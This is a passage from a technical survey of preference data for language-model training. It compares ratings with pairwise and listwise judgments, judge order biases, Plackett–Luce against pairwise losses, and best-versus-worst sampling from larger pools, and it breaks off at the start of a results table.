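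Allowing ties is one way to avoid arbitrary decisions. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked experts to sort five edited images into tiers. If one image is in the top tier, two share the second and two share the third, the ranking yields 8 pairs instead of 10, because images in the same tier are not compared. The experts worked in teams of two and discussed each list until they agreed. One team's rankings matched the majority view of the full group of experts over 97% of the time. This agreement is high, but the tiers had already removed the closest pairs and discussion had settled some disagreements.

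These studies leave it unclear whether people judge a pair less reliably when it is part of a longer list. Ouyang and colleagues give one agreement rate for lists of all lengths, 72.6% among the labelers who produced the training data. They cite 73% for researchers comparing two summaries in an earlier project. The similar rates suggest that ranking four to nine responses doesn't greatly reduce agreement, but the tasks and the people were different. A clean test would have the same labelers judge the same responses both in pairs and in longer lists, but none of the human studies above did this.

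### One at a time or two at a time

Researchers have tested the change from rating one response to comparing two much more carefully than the change from comparing two to comparing many. The usual argument for pairs is that people use rating scales differently. One labeler's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6, but both can say which of two responses they prefer.

Rating responses one at a time often gives a different result from comparing them in pairs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses, and separately asked which response in each pair was better, with "equal" as an option. They checked whether the higher-rated response was also the one preferred. The ratings disagreed with 59% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo.

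The problem is less serious than these headline figures make it look, because most of the disagreements are cases where one format produced a tie and the other did not. Ratings and comparisons favored different responses in 14% of the human cases and 9% of the AI cases. But ties were so common that these reversals made up about a third of the human cases where both formats named a winner.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same 33 people rate and directly compare the responses in the same 720 pairs, at different times and in a different order. A person's ratings and comparisons gave the same verdict 60% of the time and opposite verdicts 12% of the time. When two different people made direct comparisons, they gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered the labels about as often as changing the person did. Comparisons were no more reliable than ratings, with a weighted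 kappa between annotators of 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for preferences inferred from ratings. Annotators also disagreed about mostly different pairs in the two formats, so the responses alone did not explain the disagreement.

The result was different for paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's $W$, where 1 means identical rankings). Comparisons required 45,900 judgments and ratings only 3,750, but the gap remained after Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. Perhaps experts who share criteria gain more from direct comparison than students asked to judge "quality" in general, but the two studies differ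 in too many ways to tell.

The choice of format also affects how good the resulting model appears. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small model. When human judges compared responses with answers from a stronger reference model, random responses from the small model won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained reward model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained one's picks won 45.1%. When people rated the responses one at a time, the two reward models gave almost the same improvement, about 5 and 4 points. Some of the apparent advantage of training on comparisons may therefore come from testing with comparisons too.

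### AI judges and single scores

AI judges often give many responses the same score when they score them one at a time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores tied in 67% of pairs, and picking the highest-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The judge's scores correlated reasonably well with the reference labels overall (0.47), but much of this came from differences between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, which is all that matters for selection, the correlation was 0.27. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

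By contrast, *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found that models trained on preferences from single scores did better on all five benchmarks than models trained on preferences from pairwise scoring, with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The two results are compatible if ties do less harm in training than in best-of-n. A developer building a dataset can drop a tied pair and use another prompt, whereas best-of-n has to return a response for every prompt.

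Pairwise judging has faults too. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews evidence that pairwise judges agree better with people but are more easily swayed by length and tone, while judges that score responses one at a time are easier to fool with responses written to exploit them. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A knockout or sorting method then has no consistent ranking to find, so developers who want a full order may have to compare every pair.

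### Order effects in pairs and lists

The order in which responses appear can change an AI judge's verdict even when there are only two. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) showed each of four judges 1,200 pairs in both orders and made them choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict 50% of the time. Some pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, which would make any judge's forced choice unstable.

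The standard remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the judge's preference counts only if both answers agree, and otherwise the winner is chosen at random. This doubles the number of calls but cancels a simple preference for the first or second position.

Longer lists are harder to correct in this way. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which two AI judges ranked lists of responses, shown in random order, by how funny or persuasive they were. On the main humour test, Llama 70B gave the first response in the list the lowest rank in 39% of cases, and Qwen 72B did so in 67%. An unbiased judge would do this 20% of the time if the lists had five responses, as in the rankings that the researchers had people check. Qwen's rate was only 4% in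 one of the other tests, so a developer can't measure the bias once and subtract it.

Checking every order is feasible for two responses, but nine can appear in 362,880 orders, which is too many to check. Rotating the list so that each response takes each place once needs only nine calls, though each response keeps the same neighbours. Using a random order takes even fewer calls and stops the bias from favouring one source of responses on average, but any single ranking can still be wrong.

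*You Only Judge Once* (2026) trains a reward model that reads all the responses together and gives each one a score in a single pass. The computation needed no longer grows with the number of pairs, but a response's score can still depend on which other responses are in the list.

### Benchmarks that ask for the best of several

Judges score lower on benchmarks that ask for the best of several responses than on those that use pairs. This alone is weak evidence that longer lists make judges less reliable. A judge that is right in 80% of pairs, with independent errors, would prefer the best of four responses to all three others only 51% of the time, even if it never saw more than two responses together. The expected score from random guessing also drops, from 50% with two responses to 25% with four.

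*CompassJudger-2* (2025) reports several judges' accuracy on both pairs and longer lists from the same benchmark, RMB. One judge, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, got 84.8% of pairs right and found the best response in 74.2% of longer lists. Another judge's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.5%. Even with only two rivals in each list, independent errors would have lowered the first judge's accuracy to 72% and the second's to 62%. Both did better than that, probably because a response that clearly beats one rival tends to beat the others too. The drops therefore don't show that longer lists made the judges worse at comparing.

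*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy among judges of research agents, which are AI systems that gather evidence and write up answers. Judges picked the verified answer less often when it was compared with four to seven flawed alternatives instead of one. But the pick was whichever answer the judge scored highest, so the extra alternatives mainly gave the judge more chances to overrate a bad answer.

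*RewardBench 2*, a widely used test of reward models, comes closer to varying the list length. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built it mostly from prompts with one correct response and three wrong ones. They tried two ways of using a language model as the judge, showing it all four responses together or having it rate each alone from 1 to 10. The single ratings often tied. However, they report whichever method worked better for each model, so the published scores do not show how seeing the whole list affects a judge.

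### When an extra response changes the verdict

Luce's choice rule from the previous section makes the strong assumption that adding a response to a list doesn't change the odds between any two already on it. If a judge prefers A to B by three to one, a third response C may take choices from both, but the odds between A and B stay at three to one. Training on pairs taken from a longer list makes a similar assumption, since it treats a ranking of A above B as the choice the judge would have made between those two alone.

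Adding a third option can change how people choose between two others, A and B. In the decoy effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues demonstrated in 1982, the added option is worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect, and its presence draws people towards A. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes this experiment and adapts it for language models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. A weaker third candidate raised the chances of whichever candidate clearly outdid it, but not for every job. In the paper's first experiment with GPT-4, the effect did not appear for mechanical engineers.

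*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a preregistered study, measured how often one extra option changed the top choice when a model called Jev sorted bank customers' questions into categories. Adding an unneeded category changed the top choice in 5–6% of cases, and adding a near-copy of an existing category changed it in 15%. Where the original choice was close, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. The decoy effect did not appear, and an option similar to one of the two leading categories instead tended to shift the odds towards the other.

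Sorting customers' questions is very different from judging essays, but near-copies are common in preference training, where one policy may write all the responses to a prompt. If response judges behave like Jev, a good answer that appears in three slightly different versions could lose ground to a weaker answer that appears once. A developer can reduce this risk by removing near-copies from the list or by having the judge compare two responses at a time.

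## Is a full ranking a better training signal than pairs?

Once a judge has ranked several responses to a prompt, a developer can train on the ranking in three ways:

- keep one pair, often the best response and the worst, and discard the rest;
- break the ranking into all the pairs it implies and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT (statisticians call this rank-breaking);
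- fit the whole order at once with a Plackett–Luce loss.

Keeping only one pair discards most of the information in the judge's ranking. It is less clear whether fitting the full ranking works better than using all the pairs, since both start from the same ranking.

### The Plackett–Luce loss

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each choice follows Luce's rule, so the probability of the order $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ is

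$$\prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses, the Plackett–Luce model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. If three responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, the judge picks A first with probability 0.665 and then B over C with probability 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

Rank-breaking instead multiplies three pairwise probabilities: 0.731 for A over B, 0.881 for A over C and 0.731 for B over C. The product, 0.471, is lower than the Plackett–Luce probability because rank-breaking treats the pairs as independent, which allows circular results. At these scores, 13% of the probability goes to circular results, which no ranking can contain. The Plackett–Luce model divides all of the probability among the six possible orders.

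The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the loss in this example is 0.72. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) says this is the loss used in ListMLE, a 2008 method for learning to rank items such as search results.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write out the DPO version. If a policy is optimal for some reward under the usual KL penalty, that reward must equal

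$$g(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $g(y)$ is the quantity that the DPO loss computes for each response, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so at each stage of the ranking it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $Z(x)^\beta$, and cancels. Writing $g_i$ for $g(y_i)$, the loss becomes

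$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{g_j}}$$

For $K = 2$ this is ordinary DPO.

### Which responses go up and which go down

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model and every $g_i$ is zero, so the first push on each response's score depends only on its rank. For a list of four, the pushes are:

| Rank | Best against worst | All pairs, averaged | Best against the rest | Plackett–Luce |
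|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.08 | −0.25 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.08 |

"Best against the rest" uses only the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss. These losses push on the responses' scores, but the responses share the model's parameters, so their actual probabilities can move differently.

The Plackett–Luce loss pushes hardest on the worst response because that response loses at every stage, and each stage splits the downward push among fewer responses. The imbalance grows with the list because the push on the best response can never exceed 1, while the push on the worst grows roughly like $\log K$, reaching −1.8 for nine responses and −4.2 for a hundred. The loss also raises many mediocre responses. In a list of a hundred, the first 63 get an upward push, compared with the first 50 when the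 developer uses all pairs.

*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which focuses on harmful answers, mainly objects that training on a full ranking can reward them. If only the top response is harmless, a Plackett–Luce loss still raises the second one for being less harmful than the third.

Other listwise losses distribute the pushes differently. *Follow the Winners* (2026) describes LiPO, which weights each pair by its contribution to a ranking metric. With the weights Zou and colleagues quote, the pair ranked first and second counts about five times as much as the pair ranked third and fourth, other things being equal.

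### What the whole order adds in theory

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compared the full Plackett–Luce fit with rank-breaking. It assumed that judges' rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as if developers trained only the last layer of the reward model. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, which supports Ouyang and colleagues' use of rank-breaking. The full fit is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that its estimates vary less once there are enough rankings. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine items, the full fit had the smaller error, and the gap was wider for nine items.

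The theorem does not say how large the advantage is, but one can calculate it for responses of about equal quality. The table gives the value of one ranked list, measured in independent two-way comparisons:

| List length | One random pair | Only the winner | All pairs | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.9 | 21.2 | 25.2 |

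Nearly all of the gain comes from using the whole list, and little from the choice between the last two columns. A developer who breaks rankings of four into pairs needs about 6% more rankings to match the full fit. This rises to 14% for rankings of nine and approaches a third for very long lists. A list of four takes about as much computation as two separate pairs, since the model processes four responses either way, but it is worth nearly four comparisons.

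The "only the winner" column never exceeds 2. This fits a result in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), which studies how many trials are needed to find a nearly best option. If each trial reveals only the winner, larger sets reduce that number by at most a constant factor. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that revealing the top $m$ in order reduces it by a factor roughly proportional to $m$.

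All of this assumes that judges are as reliable on lists as on pairs, which the previous section left open. It also assumes that the random errors in rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. In many language-model experiments, including two of those below, the ranking comes from sorting a reward model's scores, so it has no such noise to average out. For these experiments, the efficiency theorem does not establish which loss will train the better policy.

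A theorem from Zou and colleagues suggests the opposite. Their upper bound on the error of the Plackett–Luce fit grows with the square of the list length, while the bound for their own loss grows linearly. But Zhu and colleagues had already derived a bound of the same form and said it was probably loose, so the faster-growing bound doesn't show that the Plackett–Luce fit has larger errors.

### Hard Preference Sampling with 5 to 100 responses

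The method Zou and colleagues propose, Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), trains on the top response and one other from the list. It draws the other at random, with a preference for low-reward responses early in training and for high-reward ones later, since these "hard" cases are the easiest to mistake for the best. They generated 100 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on different numbers of them. The comparison was DPO on the best and worst responses. Each cell gives DPO first and HPS second:

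| Responses per prompt | BLEU | Reward | Margin | Length-adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.229 / 0.229 | 0.432 / 0.431 | 0.17 / 0.60 | −0.52 / −0.27 |
| 20 | 0.231 / 0.224 | 0.430 / 0.432 | 0.23 / 0.82 | −0.49 / −0.18 |
| 50 | 0.230 / 0.230 | 0.431 / 0.431 | 0.28 / 1.65 | −0.51 / 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.230 / 0.232 | 0.431 / 0.430 | 0.35 / 2.72 | −0.46 / 2.04 |

BLEU measures overlap in wording with the answer that people preferred. The reward comes from a different reward model than the one used in training. Both scores were almost the same with 5 responses as with 100. They may be too insensitive to show a difference, because the model's reward was already 0.425 before any preference training.

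The margin is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. A margin of 2.72 means that training multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 15, while a margin of 0.60 means it multiplied them by about 1.8. HPS with a hundred responses therefore taught the model to separate preferred from rejected responses much more sharply.

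Zou and colleagues take the wider margin to mean fewer harmful or unwanted answers, but the margin is not enough to support that claim. It compares two fixed texts and can widen while both become less likely. If the preferred response falls to 37% of its former probability and the rejected one to 2.4%, the margin is about 2.7, and the model may now be writing something else. The HPS loss also favours wider margins at larger $n$ by construction. In the form that Zou and colleagues analyse, it is the DPO loss with $\log(n-1)$ subtracted from the preferred response's lead. The subtracted term is 1.4 for five responses and 4.6 for a hundred, which would tend to widen the margin even if the model learned nothing from the extra responses.

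Their other results suggest that margins are a poor guide to quality. On one dataset HPS had a far larger margin than DPO (2.72 against 0.35), and on a second the two were nearly equal (−5.36 against −5.44). Yet a Qwen2.5-72B judge preferred HPS by almost the same amount on both (59% wins and 14% losses on the first, 56% and 11% on the second). These win rates are better evidence that HPS helps, but they don't show that a larger pool helps, because the comparison across pool sizes used only the measures in the table.

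The full Plackett–Luce loss did poorly here. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. The Plackett–Luce model averaged 3.69, compared with 3.82 for DPO on single pairs, 3.93 for HPS and 3.63 for the model before preference training. Plackett–Luce training took 168 hours of GPU time and DPO took 63. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but there is no sign that processing all the responses justified the extra GPU time.

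### The same rankings with a different loss

An experiment has to hold the rankings fixed to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of seeing more responses. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) did this for simulated robot arms. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked lists of three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing its task. One reward model learned from the rankings with a Plackett–Luce loss and another from all the pairs they imply, with the same list length and number of judge calls.

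Across three tasks and three list lengths, rank-breaking had a higher average success rate than Plackett–Luce in six of the nine comparisons. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest difference was on the button-pressing task with lists of five, where Plackett–Luce succeeded 26% of the time and rank-breaking 7%.

A third reward model was trained on single pairs, again with the same number of judge calls. Its success rate across the three tasks averaged 55%, against 52% for Plackett–Luce and 54% for rank-breaking averaged over list lengths, even though it was trained on fewer images. Each setting had only five runs, and results varied so much between runs that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. Katkuri and colleagues also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in which rank-breaking did better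 in practice than Plackett–Luce on the same rankings and needed less computation.

The closest test on language models slightly favours Plackett–Luce. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) took five responses per prompt from five different models, sorted them by reward, and trained with pairwise DPO and its Plackett–Luce version for the same number of steps. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the reward ranking and the ranking given by each trained model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. For three models, the correlation was 0.100 with pairwise DPO and 0.113 with Plackett–Luce, 0.042 and 0.047, and 0.448 and 0.453.

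Methods trained for the same number of steps may not see the same amount of data. A ranking of five responses breaks into ten pairs, so if a batch holds as many pairs as it would rankings, DPO covers a tenth as many rankings in the same number of steps. That difference alone could explain gains this small. Haldar and colleagues also found that longer rankings gave better results, but longer rankings include more responses as well as more information about their order, so the improvement may come from either.

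Changing to a different ranked loss mattered more. Their method, f-RPO, builds one distribution that favours high-ranked responses and another that favours low-ranked ones, and trains the policy to tell them apart. An f-divergence is any of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, including KL divergence and total variation. With total variation, the loss for one list comes down to

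$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i} w_i\, \sigma(g_i)$$

where the weights for a list of four are 0.50, 0.25, −0.11 and −0.64. These are close to the Plackett–Luce pushes in proportion, so the two losses start out similarly. They diverge later because $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends. A response whose score is already very high or very low gets little further push, even if it is in the wrong place.

The correlations with this loss were 0.149, 0.129 and 0.486. In a separate test of writing quality on four models, GPT-4.1 mini preferred answers from models trained with this loss to those of the untrained model between 55% and 95% of the time. It preferred answers from models trained with Plackett–Luce DPO between 49% and 69% of the time. The test did not include pairwise DPO, so it doesn't show whether training on rankings produces better writing than training on pairs.

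### Rankings that contain mistakes

A full order includes the close calls that judges get wrong most often, and the Plackett–Luce loss fits them along with the rest. Wu and colleagues protect against this by assuming that a share $\rho$ of the ranking's probability might belong to some other order, and training against the worst possibility:

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed order}) + \rho\,\ell(\text{worst order})$$

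Here $\ell$ is the Plackett–Luce loss. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order is always the reverse of the model's current one, so sorting the scores finds it without trying every order. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the observed order has a loss of 0.72 and the reversed order has a loss of 3.72. With $\rho = 0.1$, the combined loss is 1.02.

The second term grows as the scores spread apart, which discourages overconfidence. With two responses and $\rho = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the observed winner a 90% chance, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%. In experiments, the correction did little harm when the rankings were clean and helped when they were corrupted, especially when the errors were severe and near the top of the ranking. It also made longer lists more dependable when a reward model ranked fresh samples from the policy.

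### Groups that disagree

Some inconsistency in preference data arises because people want different things, and in that case a full ranking contains information that its separate pairs do not. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, one that ranks four responses A, B, C, D and another that ranks them B, A, D, C. Pairwise data would show that half of people prefer A to B and half prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same people. The pairwise data would be identical if the groups' rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of any three responses would not distinguish the two cases either, but rankings of all four would.

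In general, a mixture of $k$ Plackett–Luce models, one for each group of people, cannot be identified from rankings of fewer than $2k$ responses. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three groups need at least six, unless the dataset links several judgments by the same person. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on synthetic data with three or four groups, it assigned people to groups no better than guessing when given pairs, but recovered the groups when given longer rankings.

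Few datasets have rankings that long, so their method adds new responses from the base model below the ones that people ranked. On real preference data, the method improved the sorting into groups by an average of 43.7% and ranking accuracy by 15.2%, compared with a single Plackett–Luce model or a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. This placement of new responses is partly guesswork, but when Li and colleagues scored them, about 81% did belong below the existing ones, and none reached the top two places.

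## What happens when training pairs come from the extremes of a larger pool?

Developers who keep only one pair from a scored pool usually take the best response as the chosen one and either the worst or a random other response as the rejected one. Either way, the quality gap between the two tends to widen as the pool grows. If quality is normally distributed, the best and worst of five responses are 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 200 are 5.5 apart. The average gap between the best response and a random other one is 1.5 standard deviations in a pool of five and 2.8 in a pool of 200.

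Judges rarely mislabel pairs whose responses differ so widely in quality, but the training data then contain few close comparisons. This seems to harm reward models less than policies trained with DPO.

### Easier labels for reward models

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *West-of-N*. They trained a first preference model on half of a set of human comparisons. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from the policy and used the first model to pick the best and worst in a knockout tournament. They then trained a final reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and the human ones.

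The table gives their results for summaries of Reddit posts. In the last column, the reward model picks the best of 64 summaries, and a separate judge model compares the pick with a single summary from the same policy.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Win rate of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
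| The same, plus best of 64 against a random other | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With a pool of two, the first model has to label every pair, including those whose responses it can't tell apart, and the final model learns the first model's mistakes. Accuracy rose as the pool grew. For comparison, doubling the human data typically adds about one point of accuracy.

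Pace and colleagues also prove that if the first model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the best-versus-worst label in a very large pool is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. An error of at most 5 percentage points would mean at least 90% correct labels. However, the condition has to hold for every pair, including those with the strange responses at the extremes, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong. They saw no sign of this problem with pools of up to 64 responses.

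Cleaner labels are probably only part of the explanation. The best of 64 responses scores about 2.4 standard deviations above a random other one, while two random responses differ by only 1.1. Best-versus-random pairs should therefore have cleaner labels than random pairs, yet their accuracy was slightly lower. That difference may be noise, but the choice of rejected response also affects what the reward model learns.

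### The score that these pairs teach

Pukdee and colleagues derived this score by first simplifying the recipe. The chosen response is still the best of $n$, but the rejected one is a fresh sample from the policy, independent of the pool. Write $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ for the probability that $y$ is the best of $n$, and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the policy. When responses A and B appear together in a pair, A is the chosen one with probability

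$$\frac{P_{\text{best}}(A)\,\pi(B)}{P_{\text{best}}(A)\,\pi(B) + P_{\text{best}}(B)\,\pi(A)}$$

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula if each response has the score

$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

A reward model with enough data and flexibility will learn this score, up to a constant for each prompt. The ratio inside the logarithm is the best-of-n multiplier from earlier, $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the policy's responses that are worse than the one being scored. When no single response is very probable, the learned score is therefore $(n-1)\log F$ plus a constant.

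Because $F$ rises with true quality, the learned score puts all responses in the right order. The spacing is another matter. Two responses end up far apart if many of the policy's responses fall between them, even if the true difference in quality is small. The spacing also grows with the pool. The table shows how confident the reward model becomes that the better of two responses would win:

| Responses compared | $n = 2$ | $n = 4$ | $n = 16$ |
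|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile against 90th | 52% | 57% | 81% |
| 90th percentile against 50th | 64% | 85% | 99.99% |
| 10th percentile against 1st | 91% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

These pairs train the reward model to separate bad responses from terrible ones much more strongly than good responses from excellent ones. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate pool of $n$, the score becomes $(n-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, which separates responses equally strongly at both ends of the quality range. Even with $n = 2$, the reward model would give a response at the 99th percentile a 92% chance of beating one at the 90th. Picking the best of 64 summaries depends on telling good responses from excellent ones, which may be why Pace and colleagues got better picks when they trained on best-versus-worst pairs.

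In practice, both responses come from the same pool, so the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly. A judge who makes no mistakes always labels a given pair the same way, so the reward model can keep lowering its loss by moving the two scores further apart unless something limits them. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with such a limit, the learned margins approach those of the simplified recipe as the pool grows. The average squared difference between the two sets of margins is at most proportional to $1/(n-1)$ for best-versus-random pairs and shrinks exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs.

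### Wider margins but fewer links

The growing margins help when data are limited. A reward model trained on a finite number of comparisons estimates every score with some error, but an error changes the order of two responses only if it exceeds the margin between them. Margins grow in proportion to $n$, so errors are less likely to change the order when the pool is larger.

The drawback is that responses of middling quality rarely appear in the comparisons when pools are large. With best-versus-worst pairs from pools of two, 75% of pairs include a response from the middle half of the policy's output. This falls to 44% with pools of five and 2% with pools of sixteen. A reward model trained on pairs from pools of sixteen is trained almost entirely on very good and very bad responses, so it has little data on how to order the rest.

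Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\left[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\right]}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, there are two reward functions that nearly agree on the training pairs but differ on the test pairs, so we can't tell from the training data which is right.

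The comparisons in preference data can be drawn as a graph, with a line between every two responses compared. When the rejected response is an independent sample, a large pool produces a star, with the best response in the centre and a line to each of the others. With best-versus-worst pairs, the only line joins the best response to the worst, so the data don't compare any of the responses in between.

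Pukdee and colleagues' theorem does not establish their description of connectivity as shrinking exponentially as the pool grows in the star case. Their lower bound shrinks exponentially, but their upper bound contains a term that does not depend on $n$. A star links every response to every other through the centre. If all responses are equally likely and the test compares all pairs equally often, a full star has at least half the connectivity of data that compare all pairs equally often.

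When each training pair consists of the best and worst responses in a pool, the probability of getting any pair other than the best and worst possible responses falls exponentially as the pool grows. If no single response is likely, though, the pool must be enormous before that is the only pair left.

Their accuracy bound combines the two effects. For any threshold $k > 0$, the share of test pairs that the reward model orders correctly is, with high probability, at least

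$$\Pr\left(\left|\log\frac{F}{F'}\right| \ge k + \frac{M}{n}\right) - \frac{D\,C}{n^2k^2\lambda}$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are the quantiles of the two responses, $M$ and $D$ are constants, and $C$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A larger pool helps through $n$ and hurts through $\lambda$. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use large pools when labels are scarce. When labels are plentiful, they should use small pools and spend the savings on more comparisons.

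The bound probably understates the disadvantage of a large pool, because $C$ also grows steeply with the range of scores the reward model can give. That range has to be wide enough to cover margins that grow with $n$.

### Tests with synthetic and real prompts

In the synthetic test, 16 items served as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network defined the true reward. Pukdee and colleagues drew the rejected responses independently and averaged the results over 20 runs. With few comparisons, larger pools gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more comparisons, a pool of $n = 2$ did at least as well as any larger pool. At 131,072 comparisons, it beat $n = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points.

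These pairs form something close to a star, so lost connectivity is probably not the only reason. Overly predictable outcomes could do the same damage. By the formula above, with $n = 8$ a median response beats the best one in 0.8% of the pairs that contain both, and a response at the 25th percentile does so in about 1 in 16,000. The data rarely pair the median response with the 25th-percentile one, so the reward model has to order them largely from these rare wins.

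Conditions were also unusually favourable to small pools. With 16 prompts and 16 responses, there are only 1,920 possible comparisons, so the largest dataset covers each about 68 times on average, far more than any real preference dataset does.

The second test used UltraFeedback prompts, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a strong existing reward model as the source of true rewards. The reward model being trained was a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. Larger pools again helped when comparisons were few. Training on 2,048 comparisons from pools of sixteen gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 comparisons from pools of two. With more data, the small pools matched the accuracy of the larger ones but never exceeded it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs don't cover all responses evenly.

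The two matching datasets had very different costs:

| | 2,048 comparisons, $n = 16$ | 8,192 comparisons, $n = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Judgments, if the judge sees two at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

Finding the best of sixteen responses takes 15 pairwise judgments, so the large pools would need almost four times as many judgments here. They reduce labelling work only if choosing from sixteen takes little more effort than choosing from two, as it might with pictures. However, they need fewer prompts, which could matter in a specialised field.

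The judge made no mistakes in either test, because the same scores determined both the pairs and the right answers. The tests therefore leave out the main benefit Pace and colleagues saw, which was fewer wrong labels. They also leave out the main danger, a judge that is wrong about the extremes.

### DPO with pools of 2 to 400

Xiao and colleagues tested extreme pairs in DPO most thoroughly. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned on chat data and one tuned by the model's developer. A reward model scored the responses, and they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

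These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the average distance between best and worst if rewards are normally distributed:

| Pool size | Distance between best and worst (standard deviations) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
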